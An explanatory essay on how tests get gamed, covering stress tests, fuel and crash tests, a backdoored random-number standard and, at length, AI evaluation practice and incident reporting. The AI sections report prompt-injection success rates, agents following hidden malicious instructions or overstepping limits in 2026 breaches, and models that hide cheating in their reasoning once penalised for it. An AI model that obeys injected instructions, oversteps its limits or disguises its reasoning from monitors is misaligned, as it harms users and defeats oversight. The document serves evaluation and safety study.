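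In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its full stress test models. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, complained of the tests' limited transparency, large year-to-year swings in results and lack of a meaningful appeals process, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. Her argument has some force, since a bank should be able to check a calculation that requires it to hold billions of dollars more, and outside experts might find errors the Fed had missed.

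Barr voted against the proposal, and his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) warns of a "model monoculture", in which banks neglect their own ways of measuring risk and concentrate on passing the Fed's test. They might all buy the assets that the Fed's models treat leniently, leaving the whole system exposed if those assets lost value. Barr also expected banks to object to the parts of the models that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about the parts that underestimate risk, so repeated consultations could steadily weaken the test.

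Some banks had already gamed the test without seeing the full models. In the late 2010s they bought financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and buying them reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But Barr says banks could not have afforded to keep renewing the contracts as a real recession began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem. Secrecy did not prevent this gaming, though full disclosure would probably make gaming easier.

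Barr also calculated that the Fed's proposed models for credit, market and operational risk would have made the banks appear to have about $115 billion more capital after the imagined crisis in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected changes to its bank revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted the offset would last.

In February 2026 the Fed kept banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones using models that incorporated public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr had predicted that consultation would make the test stagnate. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), he said this was already happening, since the requirements would not reflect the banks' latest risks. The one-year delay is far shorter than the time OFHEO went without updating its estimates, but it shows that consultation can hold up changes to the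 requirements.

The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes together to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total. The Fed will also test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks each year and count the worse result (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*), which should make the test a little harder to game.

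The Fed will first use the new models in 2027, so the monoculture Barr described is still a prediction. He had suggested cutting the link between the test and capital requirements. The Fed would set those requirements by ordinary regulation and could then test banks against several unpublished scenarios. Banks would gain less by gaming the results, but Barr acknowledged that the requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely.

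### Fuel tests that drifted away from the road

The European Union has set limits on carbon dioxide emissions from new cars since 2009. Carmakers show that they comply by testing cars in a laboratory, and buyers use the same results to compare models. *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) explains that the old test, the New European Driving Cycle, was not designed to measure average fuel use, and that carmakers appeared to be exploiting the leeway it allowed. For example, they could start the test with a fully charged battery, which reduced the work the engine had to do.

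The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, exposed the problem by comparing official figures with fuel use on the road. By 2017 it had found that new cars used 42% more fuel than their official figures, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*. The gap had more than quadrupled since 2001 and cost a typical driver about €400 a year.

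A more realistic test, known as WLTP, replaced the old one from September 2017. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) quotes the ICCT's Peter Mock as warning that the new test had loopholes that could let the gap grow again, and this seems to have happened. In 2018, the gap for cars registered in Germany was 33% under the old test and 8% under the new one, according to ICCT. Air Quality News' *Real world emissions from cars now 14% higher than official figures claim* reported that the gap under the new test had risen to 14% by 2022, based on about 162,600 cars whose owners had recorded their fuel use on a website.

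Over a longer period, much of the apparent reduction in CO2 emissions appeared only in laboratory tests. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024) estimates that official emissions fell by 28 grams per kilometre between 2009 and 2022, from 146 to 118, after adjusting for the change of test. Emissions on the road fell by only 10 grams, from 172 to 162. The limits may have helped to reduce road emissions, but they achieved much less than regulators would have concluded from the test alone.

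The carmakers' association, ACEA, objected that the ICCT's road data were not fully representative, according to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. Drivers who record every tank of fuel may well differ from other drivers, but this would explain a widening gap only if those differences had grown too. ACEA preferred data from the meters that the EU has required in new cars since 2021, which record fuel use and distance travelled.

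ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026) used meter data from about 8 million cars and found a much larger problem with plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel. In 2023 these cars emitted about five times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures indicated. The excess had grown from 265% in 2021 to 400%, according to EVMagz, mainly because the official calculation overestimates how often people drive on battery power. Because the error is so much larger for plug-in hybrids, it can change how cars rank and mislead buyers about which is cleaner.

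According to European Environment Agency guidance, EU law requires the European Commission to use the meters to check that official figures still represent real driving. The official figures still come from the laboratory test, though. An earlier ICCT paper, also titled *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values?*, says the Commission must assess in 2027 whether to adjust each carmaker's average emissions for performance on the road from 2030.

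### The side of the car that nobody tested

Firms can respond narrowly to a safety test even when no law requires the test, as a crash test in the United States shows. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began crashing cars into a rigid barrier that struck only the outer quarter of the front, on the driver's side. Buyers pay attention to the institute's ratings, so many carmakers strengthened their cars to get good ones.

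In 2016 the institute ran the same crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings for the driver's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, protected the passenger well enough to earn a good rating. The Toyota RAV4 would have earned a poor one. The institute had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. This was reasonable, because every car has a driver and many have no front passenger, but some carmakers had left the passenger's side weaker for years.

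The institute began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017 and soon required a decent rating for its highest award. Of the first 13 midsize cars it rated, ten earned a good rating. Carmakers had already been able to protect passengers, and they did so quickly once the institute measured that protection.

### A surgical checklist with different results

Hospitals around the world use a World Health Organization checklist to prevent mistakes in surgery. Before, during and after an operation, the surgical team stops to confirm things such as the patient's identity, the procedure and the number of instruments. In 2009 a team led by Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande reported that after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

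Ontario then required its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. In 2014 a team led by David Urbach compared results at 101 of these hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

Supporters of the checklist suspect that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations it was meant to prompt. Hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but they supplied the figures themselves, and the province published them. On this view, the checklist failed because the province had made completing it the target.

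Critics reply that the first study exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals could account for some of the fall. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

The two results may conflict less than they seem. Ontario's death rate was already below what the eight hospitals achieved with the checklist, so it had less room to fall. The Ontario figures are also compatible with a reduction of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, which would be worthwhile but much smaller than the near-halving in the first study.

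Later evidence from South Carolina gives the checklist's defenders some support. Deaths after surgery fell in 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary programme to introduce the checklist properly, but not in the state's other hospitals. However, hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and finish it may be better at improving care anyway. Nothing has replaced the checklist, and hospitals have little reason to abandon it, but a regulator would learn more by watching some operations than by counting completed forms.

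### A random-number standard with a possible back door

Encryption depends on secret keys, which computers make from random numbers. If an attacker can predict the numbers, even the best encryption is useless. In 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating random numbers. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which also spies on foreign communications.

The method used two fixed values that the NSA had supplied without fully explaining how it chose them. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the values could have kept a secret number linking them. Anyone with that number and a short stretch of the method's output could predict all the output that followed. The researchers could not tell whether anyone had the number, and NIST kept the method in its standard.

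NIST did not advise people to stop using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG until September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden said that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. NIST later removed it from the standard. Before the 2013 advice, the security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used software toolkit, and Juniper, which makes network equipment, had used it with a value of its own. In 2015 Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that somebody had replaced that value in 2012, apparently to read encrypted traffic.

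Most software used other generators, so the damage was limited. The flawed one was also easy to drop because NIST's standard included three others. The researchers had reported the flaw within about a year of the generator's approval, but NIST did not act on their findings for six years.

### A failure without an official test

CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. These organisations had bought the same product rather than relied on the same official test. The product ran deep inside the operating system and could stop a computer from starting.

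CrowdStrike had its own automated check for such updates, but a bug in the check let the faulty file through. The company then sent the file to everyone at once. Some customers had set CrowdStrike's software to stay a version behind so that others would meet any problems first, but that setting did not apply to this kind of update. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

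The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed fewer than 1% of Windows computers, so a supplier with a small share of the market can cause major disruption if enough essential services use it. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these updates in stages and given customers more control over when to install them. Either change could have limited the damage without anyone switching suppliers.

### How NIST chose AES

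By the 1990s the US government's encryption standard, DES, was too weak. In 1998 campaigners built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. NIST had already invited cryptographers everywhere to propose a replacement. It accepted 15 designs, published them all and asked people to break them.

The competitors had good reason to try, since each wanted its own design to win. They found a serious weakness in one design, MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST narrowed the candidates to five, invited more attacks, and in 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgian researchers. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

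AES now protects web traffic, phones, payments and government secrets. Researchers still try to break it, because success would make them famous, but their best general method would be only about four times faster than trying every key, and still far beyond any computer. A practical break would be a disaster, worse than the failure of almost any other standard. NIST considered naming a backup but decided against it, partly because a strengthened form of DES was still available. So far, one well-tested standard has probably worked better than a collection of weaker ones would have.

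### A backup based on different mathematics

NIST has been more cautious about encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day break some of today's methods for agreeing on secret keys. It started another open competition in 2016, and its main choice for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM, became a standard in 2024. ML-KEM relies on problems involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

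In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup to ML-KEM. HQC relies on different mathematics, error-correcting codes, so a discovery that broke ML-KEM would be unlikely to break HQC too. HQC is slower and needs more data, so NIST told organisations to keep moving to ML-KEM. It planned to finish the HQC standard in 2027. If ML-KEM failed after that, organisations would have a tested method ready, and NIST would not have to start a new competition.

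The competition had already shown why this was prudent. In July 2022 NIST kept a method called SIKE under consideration as an alternative. Within weeks, two researchers published an attack that broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer, although experts had examined SIKE for years without finding a serious weakness. Because the contest was open, the researchers found the weakness before governments and companies depended on the method.

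### Why some methods lasted

These cases are too few, and too well known, to prove a general rule. The clearest long-term successes also come from encryption, where anyone can check whether an attack works. Still, the methods differ in ways that help to explain the results:

| Method | Could outsiders examine it? | Did anyone revise it? | Was there another method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test | Yes, in full | No significant update | A fixed minimum, also too low |
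| Europe's old fuel test | Yes, against road data | Replaced from 2017 | On-board meters, from 2021 |
| Driver-side crash test | Yes, by testing the other side | Passenger side added in 2017 | Other crash tests |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Yes, and they found the flaw | Withdrawn years later | Three other generators |
| AES | Yes, before and after its adoption | No major change needed so far | Strengthened DES at first |
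| Quantum-resistant encryption | Yes, in open competition | Still developing | HQC, once finished |

OFHEO's test failed even though the agency had published all of it. Whether openness helps depends on who can use the information, and for what. An encryption method can stay secure when attackers know everything about it except the key, but a bank that knows every detail of a stress test can improve its result without reducing its risk. AI evaluations are closer to the stress test, because developers can train for them.

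Revising a test can narrow the gap between results and reality, but firms then start adapting to the new version. Europe's new fuel test cut the gap sharply, but it soon began to widen again. The AES encryption standard has lasted with little change because its users gain nothing from a misleading result and researchers still have a reason to look for flaws.

A second method can serve as a backup or as an ongoing check on the first. HQC can be kept as a backup because researchers would probably notice if somebody published a way to break ML-KEM. A safety test may fail without anyone noticing, so the second method has to run alongside it. Europe learned how far its fuel figures had drifted from actual consumption because drivers were recording what they used on the road. If it had only kept another laboratory test in reserve, it would have had no reason to run it.

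## Are official AI tests converging on one method?

Government institutes are converging on how to run and report AI tests, but they have not agreed on a single test that every developer must pass. For now, the greater risk of monoculture comes from the tools testers share, such as public benchmarks, testing software and the AI models that grade other models' answers. In 2026, a coding benchmark the whole industry had relied on turned out to have serious faults, and research on language models suggests that AI graders often make the same mistakes.

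### A common procedure

By February 2026 the US testing centre CAISI had released NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, in which a program or another AI model marks the answers to a fixed set of tasks. The centre had also hosted a meeting in San Diego of an international network of government institutes, and the network then published the points its members agreed on. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that this consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts, including the draft, and that the centre would continue to advocate for US interests in the network.

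The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 they completed their first joint guidance, *Best Practice*, for third-party evaluators. It builds on the American draft and borrows its three principles for designing a test: results should be comparable, they should hold in the real world, and the test should be worth its cost.

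| Guidance or tool | What it makes common | What it leaves open | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Steps for planning, running and reporting automated tests | Which benchmark to use | Nobody |
| The network's guidance | Scoring, record-keeping and checks on AI graders | Benchmark, prompts and settings | Nobody |
| Inspect (UK AISI) | Software for running tests and recording results | Benchmark and settings | Nobody |
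| EU code of practice | Standards that an evaluation must meet | Which test meets them | Companies that signed |

Inspect is free software that sends tasks to a model, records what it does and scores the result. Singapore's institute uses a similar tool called Moonshot. The network recommends such software because evaluators who write their own make more mistakes and produce results that are harder to repeat. Both tools come with many public benchmarks installed. This saves time, but a small evaluator will probably start with those benchmarks, and a scoring bug in a popular tool could affect many evaluators at once. Both tools are open source, so outsiders can at least look for such bugs.

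The EU code is the only binding item in the table. Companies that signed it must show that their evaluations are valid, that the results apply outside the test, and that others could reproduce them. A company could meet these conditions with a test it designed itself.

### The same scoring, but different prompts

Under the network's guidance, evaluators should always score models in a comparable way, with the same criteria and graders, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to find out.

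An evaluator giving two models a chemistry test should use the same prompt for both if she wants to know how each responds to it. If she wants to know the most each model can do, she should adjust the prompt to suit each one, because a model that misinterprets the question may look less capable than it is. This adjustment is part of elicitation.

One risk of elicitation is that the evaluator may keep adjusting the prompt until it happens to suit these particular questions. To limit this risk, the network advises her to split the questions into separate groups. She can experiment freely with two to five questions, refine the prompt on 70–80% of the full set, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run. These proportions are a rule of thumb.

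Common scoring makes models easier to compare, but it can spread the weaknesses of a bad grader. The network tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgement on a sample of answers, and suggests using several graders. It also warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards whatever is easy for a machine to mark.

The guidance doesn't cover several kinds of test that are very important for safety: tests of agents, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and propensity evaluations, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In this year's breaches, agents overstepped their limits without anyone attacking them. To foresee this, evaluators would have needed to test what agents tend to do, so a developer could follow the guidance exactly and learn little about the danger.

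The network acknowledges these gaps. It recommends combining automated tests with other methods and says many of its practices also apply to agents. Members plan to focus particularly on agents in their next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In February they had still not settled how to test a whole AI system, including its tools, or how flexible a standard report template should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

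### Three exercises in testing together

The institutes have also tested models together:

| Exercise | Led by | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | One model, as a trial of joint testing |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Two models' safeguards in ten languages |
| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Two models on fraud and data leaks in nine languages; two models on hacking tasks |

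In the language exercise, Singapore's institute gave prompts about privacy, crime, copyright and jailbreaking to two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and each marked answers in languages its staff knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English.

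Some gaps were larger than the averages. Japan's institute tested prompt injection, in which instructions in a user's message or a document are meant to override the model's original ones. These attacks succeeded against one of the models 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

Reviewers also found problems with the test itself that a single institute might have missed. One prompt was meant to get the models to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016. In the Malay translation, an English request to "forge" somebody's handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds innocent. In South Korea, four reviewers often disagreed about the same answer, and some changed their minds when they looked again.

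The agent exercise gave two models 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools for actions such as sending email and transferring money. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction. An agent could fail by doing something dangerous or by refusing a harmless request. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found that the models passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average.

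One of the agents scored eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English at handling sensitive information. Canadian reviewers read records of its actions and suspected that it did better only because it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. Both agents often started harmful tasks in Farsi but failed to finish them because they couldn't operate the translated tools. The reviewers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

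The institutes also learned from one exercise to the next. Japan's team noted that in the language exercise, reviewers could see the AI grader's verdict before giving their own, which might have influenced them. In the agent exercise, the organisers kept those verdicts off the main marking sheet and used two AI graders instead of one.

Still, the institutes were less independent of one another in these exercises than the list of participants suggests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, but there is no record of it running a model. The United States did not take part in the agent exercise, yet the hacking tests used its centre's version of a public benchmark, so any mistake in that version would have affected every institute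 running the tests. As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues knew of only these three published exercises, so the network had apparently published no others for more than a year.

### How much did the setup matter?

The hacking tests also measured how far a result depends on the way evaluators set up a test. UK AISI, Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office ran them, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms. They gave two freely available models, labelled E and F, 40 difficult tasks from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 easier ones from another called Intercode. Each model tried every task ten times. The institutes then changed one setting at a time:

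- **Randomness.** A setting called temperature controls how varied a model's output is. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%. Model F's scores hardly changed, perhaps because its other settings already limited the variation. (The report's summary attributes the fall to Model F, apparently by mistake.)
- **Length.** Model E used up its allowance of text in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench. Doubling the allowance barely helped, because the model mostly repeated approaches that had already failed.
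- **Prompts and tools.** Different instructions had no significant effect, and neither did taking away a tool. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python programs, the models usually ran Python through another tool instead.

The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any of these settings. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in about 68% of its attempts at Intercode and 11% of its attempts at Cybench. Both benchmarks are meant to measure hacking ability, but a regulator that used only Intercode would have thought the model much more capable than a regulator that used only Cybench. Using a common benchmark would therefore determine much more of the result than using common settings.

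This evidence comes from only two models, both more than a year old. The institutes thought more capable models might make better use of a larger allowance, and the network's 2026 guidance says that letting a model reason for longer generally improves its score.

The tests also contained faults that lowered the scores. One Intercode task told the models to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. In another task, the model had to download a file that it could not reach from inside the test environment, and both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts at Intercode and 13% of Model E's. The models could still have solved some of these tasks another way, so the faults don't explain every failure. Several institutes divided the work of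 reading the records, which made it practical to look for such problems as well as count the scores.

### When AI models do the grading

Evaluators use AI graders because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers. In the agent exercise, one grader disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was lower in the language exercise, where the models only answered questions, but still reached 18.9% in Japanese.

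An AI grader can agree with human reviewers on most answers and still miss many of the unacceptable ones. Japan's reviewers marked 400 answers from one model and judged 81 unacceptable. The AI grader agreed with them on whether an answer was acceptable 90% of the time, but it caught only 41 of the 81. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers had accepted, so all its mistakes made the models look safer. Across the whole language exercise, graders most often wrongly accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

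Adding another safety test or another grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that their mistakes are correlated. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but the largest and most accurate models also made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

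This is a problem for evaluators, who would naturally choose the most accurate models as graders. Two graders from different companies may differ less than evaluators expect. A grader that resembles the model it is marking may also accept mistakes it would have made itself. The network's advice to check a sample by hand is therefore important, although South Korea's experience shows that human reviewers need clear criteria too.

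### The coding benchmark that everybody used

SWE-bench Verified gives a model faults to fix in real software projects, then runs automatic tests on its solutions. It is called "Verified" because programmers checked its 500 problems in 2024. It became the industry's standard measure of coding ability, though no government required it.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed to solve them. At least 82 of these (59.4%), or about one in six problems in the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The proportion may be lower among the unaudited problems, because models were solving more of those. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

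Tests that reject correct solutions lower a model's score, while memorised answers raise it. The final score can therefore look plausible even though it is a poor measure of how well the model writes code. Because every developer reported results on the same benchmark, comparing their scores could not reveal the problem.

OpenAI competes with the other companies in these rankings, so it had an interest in which benchmark people used. But others could check its findings because the problems were public. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

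SWE-bench Verified measured skill rather than safety, so its failure mostly misled people about which model was better at coding. A similar fault in a test for dangerous abilities could be more serious. If the test marked a model's successful attacks as failures, the developer might think the model too weak to need stronger safeguards.

### Should a test be public?

Publishing a test lets outsiders find its mistakes, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, but it also lets developers train on the questions. They may do this without meaning to, because they train models on huge amounts of internet text. Keeping the questions private avoids that problem, but then outsiders can't easily check whether they are sound.

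In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), the country's AI safety institute proposes that evaluators be open by default. They should explain what a test measures, how they ran it, which version of the model they used and how uncertain the result is. They should also disclose any ties to the developer. But they should withhold dangerous material, such as jailbreaking methods that would help attackers and detailed questions about weapons. They should also withhold enough of the test questions to keep developers from training on them.

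The institute thinks the amount of detail shared can vary by audience. The public can have a description of the test and perhaps some invented examples. A trusted government body can see more, and the developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it.

A secret set of questions can also show whether a model has learned the public ones. Suppose a benchmark has 100 public questions and 100 secret ones of similar difficulty. If a model gets 90 public questions right but only 70 secret ones, it has probably seen the public questions or very similar ones. A gap of five points could easily be chance. The Canadian institute gives a similar warning about comparing models. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 83% is consistent with a true level between 74% and 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

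Keeping only a few questions secret may not be enough either. ISED points out that developers can use the published questions to generate many similar ones for training. It says evaluators would have to hold back a large proportion to reduce this risk substantially, but they have not agreed how much. Holding back more questions leaves fewer for outsiders to check. Letting a few independent experts inspect the secret questions before anyone uses them would partly solve this. A government institute could also keep the questions itself, the idea behind NIST's sequestered-data testbed, but people would then have to trust the institute to find and admit its own mistakes.

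Keeping a test secret also can't make it measure the right thing. Multiple-choice questions, whether public or secret, would not show how an agent behaves when it finds an open internet connection.

### How close is AI to one official method?

As of late 2026, governments in the network use fairly similar procedures to test what a model can do when software can mark the results. They have much less in common in how they test agents or what models tend to do. None of their public guidance requires every developer to pass a particular benchmark, or treats a good score as proof that a model is safe.

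Several factors also work against convergence. The network lets evaluators vary their prompts and choose their own benchmarks, and ISED warns that overly rigid standards could encourage developers to game them. Independent groups also publish their own results. METR estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, and Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, so a developer that did well on an official test could still do worse on these measures. These groups provide less of a check when they all rely on the same few benchmarks.

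The US framework for reviewing new models may be the closest thing to an official method, but it is undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers the dangers that the network's guidance leaves out. CAISI has also stopped publishing its own assessments, so outsiders can't compare new ones with the results from UK AISI and private evaluators.

A regulator could also make one method official without announcing it. The EU code lets companies choose their own evaluations, but the AI Office will have to decide whether each is good enough. If it quickly accepted reports based on one familiar benchmark and questioned everything else, most companies would soon use that benchmark. The same could happen with agent evaluations once the network publishes its next guidance, especially if its examples are the easiest tests to install and run.

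## How can a public body circulate findings and keep several methods in use?

A public body can circulate findings and keep several methods in use as long as it shares descriptions of failures rather than one approved test, and does not let developers choose their own examiners. Nobody has yet run such a system for AI. The closest law, which California's governor signed in September 2026, creates a scheme for approving independent evaluators but does not require developers to hire them.

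### Who should collect the reports?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams and pesticides. It finds that few systems both teach lessons and hold firms responsible, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. For example, a firm is unlikely to report a near miss voluntarily if it expects a fine.

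A regulator can compel firms to report and punish those that don't. This can prevent harm even if nobody learns from the reports. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because firms became more careful. But regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad, and firms disclose as little as they can.

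A separate body without powers to punish can win trust more easily, as NASA did with pilots. But NASA also runs a confidential system for American railways, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, some of which later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The AI industry also has almost no trade unions, which help run some airline schemes.

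The best arrangement is probably to require developers to report serious harm to a regulator and have a separate body take voluntary reports of near misses. But people might not know where to send a report. American cybersecurity has at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies. The US Coast Guard avoids this problem with a single centre that takes reports of spills, rail accidents and other emergencies, then forwards each to the right agency. Similarly, *FLARE-AI* (2026) offers a form that lets people send one AI report to several developers, coordinators and registries. Reporters should decide where copies of protected reports go. Otherwise, an engineer's confidential account could reach the regulator she was trying to avoid.

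The collector should also accept reports from companies that build products on other firms' models. In a European Commission survey, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. The developer of an AI model may similarly be among the last to hear of a problem. Automatic monitoring won't fully replace these reports, because people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite.

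CAISSI has ties to the White House and the Super Intelligence Force has a regulator among its leaders, so neither is a good place for the protected channel. Congress could still put the channel in either body, but engineers would need a legal guarantee that the body would not pass on their reports without their consent.

### How much should the law protect a report?

| Protection | Likely effect on reporting | What victims and courts lose |
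|---|---|---|
| None | Firms report what the law compels, and may write down less | Nothing in law, though there may be less evidence to find |
| Limited: nobody can use the report against the reporter, but the underlying facts remain available | More candid accounts, especially of near misses | The firm's own analysis of what went wrong |
| Full immunity for anything reported | The most reports | Compensation, and any chance of punishing the firm |

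Fear of lawsuits discourages reporting. According to Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians in one survey said they would be more likely to file incident reports if lawyers could not obtain them. Firms that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which makes failures harder to investigate.

Full immunity for companies that report incidents would go too far, because a company whose agent had emptied a customer's bank account could escape responsibility by reporting it. Companies can already hide embarrassing facts, as manufacturers have done by using confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public.

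Limited protection for incident reports in lawsuits therefore looks best, and American air crash investigations offer a model. People suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence, but they can use its factual records. Someone harmed by an AI agent may have less evidence than a crash victim's family, because a crash leaves wreckage, while the only record of what the agent did may be on the developer's servers. If the law protects developers' reports, it should also require developers to keep those records.

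Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose that investigators need logs of what the agent did, documents describing the system, access to the system itself, and information about the agent's tools. The incident report would contain some of this, and developers would keep the rest and provide it on request, so the body collecting reports would not have to store enormous logs. This arrangement creates a privacy problem because the logs contain users' data. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names.

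Any exemption also has to be precise. Some states once exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies used the exemption to avoid reporting breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI law that exempted failures during testing would have excluded most of the breaches of 2026.

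### What should a warning contain?

A useful warning explains the failure well enough for another developer to search for it. Ezell and colleagues group the possible causes of an agent's failure into three types. System factors are built into the agent, for example through its training or standing instructions. Contextual factors, such as the available tools and information, come from the particular task. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent understood its situation or decided what to do.

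The contextual factors in Anthropic's test breaches included the open internet connection and the instruction that told the model it had no internet access. The model made a cognitive error when it explained away signs that its target was real. Something in its training presumably made this error more likely, but Anthropic has not identified exactly what. A warning that covered the context, the error and the role of training would have prompted developers to check their models as well as their networks.

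Establishing causes takes time, so whoever issues a warning also has to say how sure they are. On the European Commission's form, firms first report only what went wrong and what probably caused it, and they give the root cause in a final report. The OECD and CSET would ask for more detailed categories from the start. Sidhu and colleagues note that open questions can produce uninformative answers unless an investigation follows. Still, the Commission's approach suits urgent warnings better, because a firm that has to choose a cause on the first day may choose the wrong one and then defend it.

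It is harder to decide whether to send out the test that found the problem. A small developer could run it the same afternoon instead of spending weeks building its own, but most of the industry might then rely on that one test.

AI adds another danger because developers can use a test to train their models. Ezell and colleagues cite research at OpenAI in which penalising models for thinking about cheating led them to hide the behaviour. If a public body circulated a test that checks a model's written reasoning for bad intentions, developers might train their models to pass it. The models might then learn to write reasoning that looks innocent while still misbehaving, which would make the test useless to everyone.

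A public body could reduce this risk by sending every developer the description immediately and providing tests only on request. It should offer at least two tests that work differently, state what each one cannot detect, and set a date on which each expires unless somebody shows it still works. Some developers would run the easiest test and do nothing else, but they would know what it could not detect.

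### Who should receive it?

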